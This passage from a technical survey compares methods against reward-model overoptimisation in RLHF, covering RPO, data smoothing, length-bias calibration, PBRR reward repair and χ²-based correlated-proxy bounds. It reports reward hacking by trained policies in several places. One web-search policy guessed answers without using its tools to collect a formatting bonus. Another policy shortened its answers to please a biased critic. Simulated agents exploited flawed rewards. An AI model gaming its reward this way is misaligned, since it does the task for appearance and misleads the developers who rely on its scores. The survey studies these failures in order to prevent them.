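RPO's regret bound also concerns the true reward. It has the same main term as PET's bound, plus KL(π_c‖π_ref)/√N for a comparison policy π_c. Unlike PET's bound, it covers comparison policies other than best-of-n. The KL term is small, although Xu and colleagues count its absence from PET's bound as an advantage. With 10,000 comparisons and a KL divergence of 5, the term adds 0.05 points, while the main term is at least 5 points for R = 3, C = 1 and log(M/δ) of 1 or more. The minimum and maximum can be swapped when the possible reward models form a convex set, which is true of linear models but usually not of neural networks.

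Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, on 150 prompts each, where sampling error alone is about 4 points. RPO also scored higher on MT-Bench (7.38 against 7.28, and 7.92 against 7.69) and slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. During training, the preferred answers kept a higher probability under RPO than under DPO. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of less overoptimisation, but the fine-tuning term raises those probabilities directly, whether or not it reduces overoptimisation.

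### Softening the labels of rare comparisons

Changing a reward model's training data can also make its estimates more cautious. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) trace overoptimisation to answers that appear in very few comparisons. They had shown in 2023 that maximum likelihood handles such answers poorly. Suppose the first of three answers has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. If the third answer wins that comparison, maximum likelihood estimates its reward as infinitely higher than the first's, because a larger gap always makes that single win more likely.

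Developers often avoid this by training for only one epoch. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if every answer starts with the same score, one gradient step ranks answers by their wins minus their losses. An answer that was compared only once stays close to its starting score, but the other answers' scores may still be far from accurate too.

Iterative data smoothing allows longer training by changing the labels along with the model. Each comparison starts with a label of 1, meaning that the winner was certain to win. After each update of the reward model with step size α, the method changes the label to

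(1 − ρ)·(old label) + ρ·σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where ρ sets how quickly the labels move toward the model's own predictions.

When every answer has its own adjustable score and the steps are small, updating the labels during training limits the influence of each comparison. If there are n comparisons, one with label y raises its winner's score at a rate of (α/n)·(y − σ(r(winner) − r(loser))), while the label falls at ρ times the same difference. Because the two changes stay in proportion and the label can fall by at most 1, one comparison can raise a score by at most α/(nρ), however long training lasts. If this limit is 0.02 and the third answer wins its only comparison, the scores of the three answers settle at about 0.44, −0.44 and 0.01. The first answer still ranks highest, and its gap over the second is 0.89, close to the true gap of 1.

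Zhu and colleagues prove a less favourable theorem. They describe training with differential equations in which the reward gap between two answers eventually shrinks to zero unless one answer wins every comparison. A developer must therefore stop training after the model has learned the common comparisons but before the preferences in their labels have faded. However, these equations do not quite match the algorithm. When answer a loses to b, the equations move the label for "a beats b" toward the model's probability that b wins, instead of its probability that a wins. Under the algorithm as stated, the gap settles at a nonzero value, as in the example.

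Neither analysis bounds regret for a neural network. When each answer has a separate score, an unseen answer keeps its starting score, which is in the middle of the range rather than at the bottom. In the four-answer example, A, B and C would end near −1, 0 and 1, and D would stay at 0. Training on these scores at β = 1 gives an average true reward of 1.29, close to the best possible 1.33. In a neural network, though, D can get a high score by resembling good answers even if no comparison includes it, and softer labels do not directly prevent this.

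In their main language-model experiment, Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to label the comparisons and stand in for the true reward. They trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters and a 125-million-parameter policy. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss under data smoothing kept falling. Even with the best checkpoint of each reward model, PPO overoptimised the ordinary model within a few thousand steps. With the smoothed model, the reward from the 6-billion-parameter model kept rising. They set ρ to 0.7, so the labels moved most of the way to the model's predictions after one epoch. The theorem assumes that the labels change much more slowly, so it does not explain this result.

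### Regularised rewards for simulated robots

*REBEL* (Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to robot control, where developers often collect comparisons throughout training. The robot's current policy produces behaviour, a teacher compares pairs of examples, and the developer updates the reward model and then the policy. The reward therefore affects which behaviour the teacher sees next, but ordinary reward fitting ignores this effect.

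To include it, Chakraborty and colleagues look for the reward that best predicts the teacher's choices on behaviour from the policy that is optimal for that same reward. An exact gradient would require inverting a matrix with a row for every policy parameter. They instead add a penalty to the log-likelihood of the teacher's choices:

λ·(V_r(π) − max over π′ of V_r(π′)),

where V_r(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns under r. The penalty is zero when π is optimal for r. They then assume that rewards are never negative and drop V_r(π), which leaves a lower bound on the objective that is easier to optimise.

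Dropping that term changes the penalty's effect. The full penalty is zero for an optimal policy however high its score, so it does not push the reward down. The shortened penalty, −λ·max V_r, favours reward functions that give their own best policy a low score, much as PET does. But because it does not subtract a reference policy's score, lowering every reward by the same amount also improves it, even though this does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length.

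The description of the algorithm is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. Its stated loss would make the teacher's choices less likely, and according to the explanation, the extra term raises the current policy's return, whereas in the derivation it lowers it. The derivation shows that the gradient of max V_r needs no second derivatives if the policy is exactly optimal, which real training only approximates. It does not prove that training converges or that the policy has low regret.

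Chakraborty and colleagues tested REBEL on simulated walking and running robots. Simulated teachers compared behaviour using the true reward, with some mistakes added. Averaged over three runs, REBEL earned more true reward than both PEBBLE, an earlier method for learning from comparisons, and a version of PEBBLE with data augmentation. Because the gains were in true reward, they were real improvements on these tasks, but the experiments did not separately test whether more cautious scores caused them.

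## Can known errors in a learned reward be found and corrected?

Retraining a reward model to be cautious also lowers the scores of good answers. A developer who knows what the model gets wrong can instead try to remove only that error. For example, if the model overrates long answers, the developer can subtract the part of each score that comes from length, though that part is hard to estimate.

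### One score, two unknowns

Write the learned reward as

r̂(y) = r*(y) + b(y),

where r* is the true reward and b is the bias. D's score of 6 is a true reward of −3 plus a bias of 9, but a true reward of 6 with no bias would give the same score. In general, for any function h, a true reward of r* + h and a bias of b − h add up to the same learned reward. However many scores a developer collects, the scores alone cannot show which split is right.

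To correct a known bias in a learned reward, the developer needs either an assumption about the bias or new feedback on the answers it affects. If the assumption is wrong, the correction can remove true reward. Subtracting a per-prompt baseline avoids this risk but cannot correct the bias.

### Estimating length bias by regression

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a finished reward model without new data or retraining. They assume that the bias depends only on a measurable feature c(y), such as the answer's length in characters:

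r̂(y) = r*(y) + b(c(y)).

They also assume that b changes gradually with length and that the dataset contains enough answers near every length. Their most important assumption is that length is unrelated to quality, so that the average true reward is the same at every length. The average learned reward at each length is then b plus a constant, and the constant cancels when a developer compares two answers.

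The simplest estimate of b averages the scores of all answers of similar length. Huang and colleagues get a more robust estimate from LOWESS, a standard smoothing method. With large datasets, it works as follows.

1. For each answer, take the third of the dataset closest to it in length.
2. Fit a straight line to those answers' scores, giving more weight to closer lengths, and read off the line's value at the answer's own length.
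3. Repeat the fit three times, giving less weight to scores far from the curve and none to scores more than six times the median distance away.
4. Subtract the fitted value from the answer's score.

Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

The correction cannot fix an error unrelated to length. If C and D are the same length, it subtracts the same amount from both rewards, and D keeps its four-point lead.

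Mixing prompts can also distort the regression, because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary zero point. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 characters that both score 0, and another has answers of 1,000 and 1,100 characters that both score 5. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.55 per 100 characters. Subtracting that trend from the scores would penalise the longer answer to each prompt.

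Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models using RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with known winners. The best version, which subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character from the reward before applying the regression, raised the average RewardBench score by 3.11 points. A few models got worse, by about one point at most. Regression alone reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, which shows that it removed the length trend but not that the trend was an error. The fixed penalty alone reduced the correlation only to 0.21, partly because it made some models prefer short answers.

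Choosing preference pairs for DPO with corrected rather than uncorrected scores raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and about 7 points for Gemma 2 9B, both models from 2024. This metric also discounts length, so it partly shares the correction's assumption. The policies trained on a fixed set of answers, so the experiment did not test whether a policy could exploit the corrected reward by writing new kinds of answers.

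### When longer answers are better

Suppose longer answers to a prompt include more of the steps a reader needs, so each extra 100 words adds 1 point of true reward. The reward model adds another 0.5 points of bias for every 100 words.

| Length | True reward | Learned reward | After subtracting the length trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 words | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 300 words | 2 | 3 | 0 |

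If other prompts follow the same pattern, the regression finds a trend of 1.5 points per 100 words and subtracts all of it, although only a third of it is bias. If the reference policy gives the three answers equally often and β = 1, training on the uncorrected reward gives an average true reward of 1.75. Training on the corrected reward gives 1.00, the same as no training, because the correction also removed all the information about quality in the learned reward.

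The regression would give the same result if the whole trend were bias, or if padding made long answers worse and the bias hid it. To tell these cases apart, a developer could add padding to an answer without changing its content and see how the score changes. *Crome*, a 2025 framework, trains reward models on a similar idea. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) says that Crome uses edited answers to teach the model to distinguish real improvements from changes of style, and that such methods typically lack rigorous guarantees.

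A correction that removes the estimated trend can still leave the policy something to exploit. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a policy on scores from a critic that favoured short answers. With the raw scores, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps, and its validation accuracy fell by 17 points. In a comparison of corrections, full debiasing made answers 34% longer, while no debiasing made them 35% shorter.

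Removing one bias from a learned reward may direct the policy toward another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this claim in its subtitle, "Single-Axis Bias Mitigations Redirect Optimization Pressure".

Other methods correct the reward without estimating a curve. ODIN trains a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, then discards the length output. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes directions correlated with length from the reward model's internal representation, which works even when the shape of the bias is unknown. *BiasReducer* (2026) chooses corrections for each dataset from predefined attributes such as length and confidence. These methods still require a way to decide how much of an attribute's effect is error. If length and quality are correlated in the data, removing the effect of length can also remove information about quality.

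### A length penalty in a recent training recipe

Developers can also penalise length without estimating the bias. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's open recipe for post-training a 106-billion-parameter model. The team noticed that answers had grown longer during earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful. In the last stage, they trained the policy with GRPO on about 76,000 prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a linear length penalty. The penalty lowers positive raw scores for over-length answers and leaves negative scores unchanged.

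This rule depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point, so adding 10 points to every answer's score would change which answers the rule penalises. This can matter in practice. The reward model's average score for preferred answers was −4.23 in the dataset that supplied the training prompts and 17.06 in another dataset, though Chang and colleagues warn against comparing scores across datasets.

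The rule could reverse the ranking of two equally long answers. If the penalty is 1 point and has no floor, an answer that scores 0.5 drops to −0.5, below an answer that scores −0.2 and is not penalised.

During the last stage, the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other tests the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The gains reflect the whole stage, and there was no comparison run without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. The team provides no theorem about the penalty.

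Chang and colleagues also corrected a reward by watching what the policy did. While training the policy to search the web, they gave a bonus for putting the final answer in a box. The policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without using its tools, so they removed the bonus.

### Repairing a reward with new comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates this cycle of training a policy, finding a fault and editing the reward. Its method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), starts from a flawed, hand-written reward r₀, but the same steps could in principle repair a reward learned from comparisons. Each round has four steps.

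1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect k trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) from that policy and k from a reference policy.
3. Ask which trajectory is better in each of the k² pairs that contain one of each.
4. Fit a correction g to all the comparisons so far, and use r₀ + g as the reward in the next round.

PBRR modifies the reward before each round of policy optimisation, using evidence about what the previous policy exploited. The reference policy supplies examples for comparison, but PBRR does not use a KL penalty to keep the trained policy close to it.

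The comparisons alone do not determine g. Suppose training without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives D. The sampled reference answers are all A or B, and annotators prefer each of them to D. Raising the scores of A and B by 7 points would fit these preferences, but B would then score highest, so the next policy would give B instead of C, the best answer. Lowering D's score by 7 points would fit the preferences equally well, and the next policy would give C.

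PBRR favours the second solution by minimising

L_pref(r₀ + g) + λ₁·L⁺ + λ₂·L⁻.

L_pref is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. L⁺ is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the original reward r₀ already ranks correctly, where g(τ) is the total discounted correction to trajectory τ. It discourages changes where r₀'s ranking matches the annotators'. L⁻ is the average of g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory in pairs that r₀ ranks wrongly. It penalises raising the preferred trajectory's reward, so lowering the other trajectory's reward usually fits the preference with a smaller penalty.

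This choice suits an optimistic reward, one that never gives a step less than its true reward. The two weights shrink as PBRR collects more pairs that r₀ ranks correctly, so the comparisons can eventually override the preference for lowering scores.

### What the regret theorems prove

Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 bound cumulative regret, which is the regret summed over T rounds. In each round, the algorithm runs two policies, and the regret is the average amount by which their true rewards fall short of the best policy's.

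The theorems assume that a trajectory's true reward is a linear function of d known features, that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the features and their weights have known size limits B and W. They also require an exploration rule for choosing which two policies to compare. After each round, the algorithm keeps the set of policies that could still be optimal given the comparisons. It compares the trained policy with the reference policy only if both are in this set and the uncertainty about their difference is at least roughly 1/C₁ of the largest uncertainty for any pair in the set, where C₁ is a constant of at least 1. Otherwise it compares the most uncertain pair.

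Theorem 4.1 also assumes that the developer knows how the environment responds to actions. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

cumulative regret ≤ C₁·(κ√λ·W + κ√d + BW√d)·√(Td).

Here λ is a regularisation constant, and κ is large when trajectories can differ greatly in reward. Dividing by T gives an average regret per round that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

The proof uses uncertainty to bound regret. With high probability, the best policy stays in the set of possible optima, and any other policy in the set is worse by at most an amount proportional to the uncertainty about their difference. This uncertainty is at most C₁ times the uncertainty about the pair the algorithm compares. Each comparison reduces uncertainty in the direction it tests, so the uncertainty summed over T rounds grows no faster than √(Td), up to logarithmic factors.

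Theorem 4.2 covers the case where the algorithm must learn how the environment responds to actions. Its bound also grows like √T, but has additional terms that increase with trajectory length and the numbers of states and actions, so the theorem gives no finite bound when states are continuous.

Both guarantees concern the true reward, but neither bound depends on the starting reward r₀, so the same bounds would hold if r₀ were zero everywhere. Apart from the factor C₁, they match the bounds for an earlier method that learns a reward from scratch. They therefore do not show that starting from a flawed reward saves comparisons.

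Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked Theorem 4.1 on three random problems with six states and three actions. Regret grew more slowly than √T over the last 25,000 of 50,000 rounds. But they had to use a much narrower confidence range than the theorem requires, because the required range would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

The main experiments switch off the exploration rule by setting C₁ to 0, because finding the most uncertain pair is intractable with neural networks. The regret bounds do not cover this version. It runs the reference policy in every round, so if that policy is suboptimal, cumulative regret grows in proportion to T.

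Theorem 4.3 gives a weaker guarantee for this version. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, because annotators have already compared the two policies' trajectories and the repaired reward agrees with all their choices. The theorem assumes that annotators make no mistakes and judge each trajectory by how far its actions fall short of optimal ones. The simulated annotators in the experiments did make mistakes, and they judged trajectories by total reward. Even when the theorem's assumptions hold, the policy can settle on something better than the reference but worse than the best. This can happen when r₀ underrates the best option and neither policy ever tries it.

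### PBRR in four simulations

The main experiments used four environments in which earlier researchers had shown that optimising a plausible reward goes wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the preferences from the true reward using the Bradley–Terry model.

| Environment | Flaw in the starting reward | Result of optimising it | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | The agent stays at the sprinkler | 361 |
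| Traffic control | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Glucose monitoring | Puts the cost of treatment first | The policy saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low | 6,241 |

Many of the comparisons share trajectories. The 361 pairs in a round of the tomato task come from only 38 trajectories, so they contain less information than 361 pairs with no trajectories in common would.

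After two repairs, PBRR earned substantially more true reward than every competing method in three environments. In traffic control, it matched a method that learned the reward from scratch, and it eventually beat the reference policy in every environment. With nine runs per method, its advantage over each competitor was statistically significant in at least one round in every environment except traffic control. No competitor was significantly better than PBRR in any round after the first comparisons.

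The tomato task shows why the other methods struggled. After 1,800 comparisons, the method that learned from scratch rewarded the agent for entering a square with a tomato, even if it had already watered that tomato, so the agent stayed on one tomato. An earlier repair method, which compared the trained policy's trajectories only with one another, learned to reward the tomatoes on the way to the sprinkler, and its agent never explored the rest of the grid. When PBRR used only the ordinary preference loss, it raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied that policy's limited route.

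A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the original one, so PBRR does not need a good reference policy. It does need a starting reward that is at least somewhat informative. In the tomato task, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance when the starting reward was a random neural network. It also did worse when the annotators made many more mistakes, so that their accuracy on a pair they had judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%.

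Glucose monitoring violates the assumption that the starting reward is optimistic. Treatment that keeps a patient healthy can be expensive, so the starting reward scores good treatment too low. PBRR still outperformed the other methods. Removing L⁻, the term that discourages raising scores, hurt performance more than removing L⁺ did, even though L⁻ was included because of the optimism assumption. L⁻ may therefore help for another reason, such as limiting how far the correction can move the reward.

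New policies trained on the repaired glucose reward reached near-optimal performance, but their true reward eventually fell when training continued well beyond the number of steps used during the repair. In traffic control and pandemic policy, longer training left performance unchanged or improved it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training any new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair rounds, because the comparisons reveal only the reward errors that affect policies trained for that long.

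## How does changing the reward compare with constraining the policy?

A developer who distrusts a learned reward can change its scores or limit how far the policy moves. These approaches overlap, because the usual KL penalty is also a change to the reward. By the definition of the KL divergence,

E_π[r̂(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[r̂(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where r̂ is the learned reward. The policy therefore trains on r̂ minus β·log(π/π_ref), an amount that changes as the policy changes.

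At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the subtracted term is zero for every answer. At the optimum for β = 1, D is about 60 times as common as under the reference policy, so its adjusted score is 6 − log 60, or about 1.91. A has become rarer, which raises its adjusted score from 0 to 1.91. B and C also end at 1.91. If the developer froze these adjusted scores and trained a new policy on them without a penalty, every policy would earn the same reward, so there would be nothing to optimise. A fixed change to the scores therefore cannot replace the KL penalty.

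A fixed change to the reward can, however, replace a change of reference policy. Suppose the developer adds m(y) to each answer's reward. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(m(y)/β)·exp(r̂(y)/β), which is also the optimum for the unmodified reward with a reference policy proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(m(y)/β). At β = 1, cutting D's score from 6 to 2 has the same effect as leaving it at 6 and using a reference policy that gives D about twice in 10,000 answers instead of once in 100. In practice, the approaches differ because an ordinary KL penalty depends only on how common an answer was before training, whereas a reward modification can also use the answer's score, its uncertainty or its length.

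### Protection against a worst-case reward

Several papers interpret regularisation as a game in which an imagined adversary lowers the reward after seeing the policy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which reductions a KL penalty protects against. If Δ(y) is the reduction for answer y, the adversary may choose any Δ that satisfies

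Σ π_ref(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

To lower some rewards, the adversary must raise others. For one prompt, a short proof shows how much damage this allows. Define q(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β), which sums to at most 1. The policy's average loss is then

E_π[Δ] = β·KL(π‖π_ref) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/q(y)).

The last sum is never negative, and it is zero when q = π. The largest loss is therefore β·KL(π‖π_ref), which the adversary causes by choosing Δ = β·log(π/π_ref). The policy's KL-penalised score equals its worst-case average reward, so maximising the score also maximises that reward.

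This guarantee covers the true reward only if the learned reward's errors satisfy the adversary's constraint. In the four-answer example they do not. D's score is 9 points too high and the others are correct, so at β = 1 the sum is 0.99 + 0.01·exp(9), or about 82. The argument still gives a bound for errors of any size. With e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y), where r* is the true reward,

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − β·log E_ref[exp(e/β)].

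For the policy trained at β = 1, the bound is 1.91 − 4.41 = −2.50. The bound is correct, since the policy's actual average is −1.26, but it is far below the reference policy's 0.65, so it gives the developer no reassurance.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general duality for any objective that is concave in how often the policy visits each state and action. They also show that the optimal policy for the regularised objective is optimal for the adversary's chosen reward without regularisation. For entropy penalties and many others, this second result does not distinguish good policies from bad ones, because every policy is optimal for the adversary's reward. That reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)]. Over a whole sequence these terms telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so every policy earns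 the same total from a given starting state.

The duality also holds in the other direction. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts from a set of possible rewards and shows that optimising a policy for the worst of them is equivalent to regularising the policy. The regulariser is the largest reduction in the policy's average reward that the set allows.

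Pessimism can be applied to the reward before training because the worst-case error for each answer doesn't depend on the policy. If the error on each answer y is at most Γ(y), the worst case subtracts Γ(y) from the reward of every answer, which lowers the policy's average reward by E_π[Γ]. A KL penalty also corresponds to a set of possible reward errors, but the worst error in that set depends on the policy, so the penalty has to change as the policy changes.

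### Using a correlation to guarantee improvement

Ordinary testing measures how well the learned reward agrees with people's judgements of typical answers, which neither kind of set describes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from this agreement by assuming that the learned and true rewards have a correlation ρ above zero under the reference policy. They define reward hacking as training on the learned reward and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. Under this assumption, the learned reward may be wrong by any amount on answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

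Their penalty uses the χ² divergence, which for a single prompt is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1.

Write σ* and σ̂ for the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the reference policy. Theorem 5.1 states that, for any policy that gives only answers the reference policy could give,

(E_π[r*] − E_ref[r*])/σ* ≥ (1/ρ)·[(E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂])/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²(π‖π_ref))].

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. Apart from ρ, a developer can estimate everything inside the brackets without knowing the true reward.

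The proof takes three steps.

1. Shift and scale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Call the results z* and ẑ.
2. The difference ẑ − ρz* has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy, because the correlation is ρ.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π_ref to π can raise the average of a function by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So E_π[ẑ] − ρ·E_π[z*] ≤ √((1 − ρ²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

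To make the guaranteed improvement as large as possible, the developer maximises

E_π[r̂] − λ·√χ²(π‖π_ref), with λ = σ̂·√(1 − ρ²).

A more reliable learned reward needs a weaker penalty. In the example, σ̂ is 0.93 and ρ is 0.50, so λ is 0.81. The resulting policy never gives A, gives D about 10% of the time and earns an average true reward of 1.16. The theorem guarantees that the policy improves on the reference policy by at least 0.30, and the actual improvement is 0.51.

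The χ² penalty also amounts to a reward modification that changes as the policy changes. It subtracts λ·(π/π_ref)/√χ² from each answer's reward, which grows in proportion to the probability ratio, whereas the amount the KL penalty subtracts grows with the ratio's logarithm. For a policy that gives D 60% of the time, the KL penalty at β = 1 subtracts 4.1 points from D's reward, and the χ² penalty at λ = 0.81 subtracts 8.2.

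### The exact worst case and when to stop

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the bound with the exact worst case. They consider every true reward whose correlation with the learned reward is ρ and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If p is the policy's gain in learned reward, in standard deviations, its worst-case gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

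ρ·p − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − p²).

The two bounds can be compared geometrically by treating rewards as vectors, with the reference probabilities as weights. Then ρ is the cosine of the angle θ between the learned and true rewards, and p/√χ² is the cosine of the angle φ between the learned reward and the direction in which the policy has moved. The worst-case gain equals √χ²·cos(θ + φ), which is positive only when θ + φ is below 90 degrees. The older bound changes sign at the same point but guarantees less improvement below that angle.

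This gives a rule for early stopping, which is to track p/√χ² during training and stop before it falls to √(1 − ρ²). In the example, θ is about 60 degrees, so φ must stay below about 30 degrees. Under an ordinary KL penalty, φ reaches this limit when β is lowered to 2.5. By then the average true reward has risen and fallen back to 0.65, its value under the reference policy. The rule prevents a loss, but to keep most of the gain, the developer would have to stop earlier, where the bound is highest.

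The table compares both bounds with what happens in the example. The changes are in points of true reward relative to the reference policy.

| Policy | Probability of D | Guaranteed change, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed change, Liu and colleagues | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| KL penalty, β = 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
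| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.60 | −2.55 | −1.91 | −1.91 |
| Best for the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Best for the bound of Liu and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The last two policies give D more often than the KL-penalised policy at β = 4, yet they earn much more true reward because they also stop giving A. In the last row, each answer's probability is its reference probability times its score divided by 0.74, so D's score of 6 makes it about 8 times as common as under the reference policy. Under a KL penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score, so a β low enough to eliminate A would make D dominate.

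### How well must the developer know the correlation?

The guarantee holds only if ρ is no higher than the actual correlation, and measuring that correlation requires true rewards. Even if a developer could obtain the true rewards of 50 answers from the reference policy, there is a 60% chance that none of them would be D. The measured correlation would then be 1, because the learned reward is exact for A, B and C, so λ would be zero and the trained policy would always give D. A smaller overestimate is also harmful. If the developer assumed ρ = 0.9 instead of 0.5, the trained policy would give D 70% of the time with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and about 45% of the time with the worst-case method.

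Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose ρ. They trained policies with several values of ρ and kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. But for any policy that has raised the learned reward, assuming a higher ρ improves the calculated worst case, whatever the actual correlation is. This criterion therefore does not test whether the assumption is true.

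The bound can also fail to help when the learned reward is good. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy has a positive bound. In one of them, with ρ up to one half, the learned reward is very low in a state where the reference policy has only one action. The policy cannot do anything about that state, but the state still lowers the correlation. Prompts with different zero points could have the same effect in RLHF. Subtracting each prompt's average score from both rewards before measuring ρ would fix this example by raising the correlation to 1, without changing which policy is best for the learned reward.

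### From single answers to sequences of actions

For an agent that takes many actions, Laidlaw and colleagues measure χ² on the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. RLHF penalties usually compare the policy's choices in each state with those of the reference policy. The two approaches coincide for single answers but can differ greatly over many steps. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step sent patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on the choices in each state cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement in true reward.

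They tested both approaches in RLHF and in the four simulations that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used for reward repair. In RLHF, they used a large reward model in place of the true reward. In the simulations, they could not calculate the occupancy measure exactly, so they trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and used its output to estimate χ². The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs, using its best penalty coefficient.

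| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on choices in each state | χ² on occupancy of states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

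Most of the gains came from penalising changes in occupancy instead of changes in choices. In glucose monitoring, a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, nearly as well as χ². On pandemic policy, a KL penalty on the states visited scored −10.24 and beat every χ² version. In RLHF, where only the type of divergence differed, χ² led by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs, so the experiment shows at most a small advantage for χ² there. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the coefficients using the true reward, which a developer could not do.

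Liu and colleagues found that the original experiments had trained the second network too little, so it underestimated how far policies had moved into states that the reference policy never visited. More training reduced these visits. Their own policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's, which is partly expected because their method optimises worst-case return directly, and remained competitive on the true reward. In RLHF, an ensemble of reward models gave only a limited improvement over the reference policy.

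Another version of the method is for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as journey time and acceleration in traffic. Ruling out other rewards makes the worst case less extreme, and the worst-case weights show which features a policy neglects. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

### When large errors are not rare enough

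Heavy-tailed errors can let a policy get a very high learned reward with almost no KL divergence and without becoming more useful. Kwa and colleagues define a heavy tail as one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. In their proof, they choose a threshold t and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t. This raises the average score by roughly c or more, because each of those scores is at least t. As t increases, the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

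If the share of reference answers scoring above t is 1/t³, a policy can gain at least 10 points by making 1% of its answers score above 1,000, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. It can gain as much by making 0.001% of its answers score above a million, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the share above t were exp(−t), which falls much faster, both strategies would require a divergence of about 10.

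A χ² penalty would penalise this strategy for the 1/t³ tail. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's gain in learned reward is at most σ̂·√χ², so a large gain requires a large χ². A heavier tail, such as one where the share above t falls like 1/t^1.5, would make σ̂ infinite and remove this protection.

Kwa and colleagues also give a case where the KL penalty works. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering β raises the average true reward without limit. Because exp(r̂/β) splits into exp(r*/β)·exp(e/β) and the errors are independent, training shifts the true reward exactly as it would without errors. The averages of these exponentials must be finite, which at small β is a stronger condition than the paper's definition of a light tail.

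The errors in the four-answer example are bounded, but overoptimisation still occurs because the error falls on the worst answer. Kwa and colleagues likewise attribute the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments to a dependence between error and quality.

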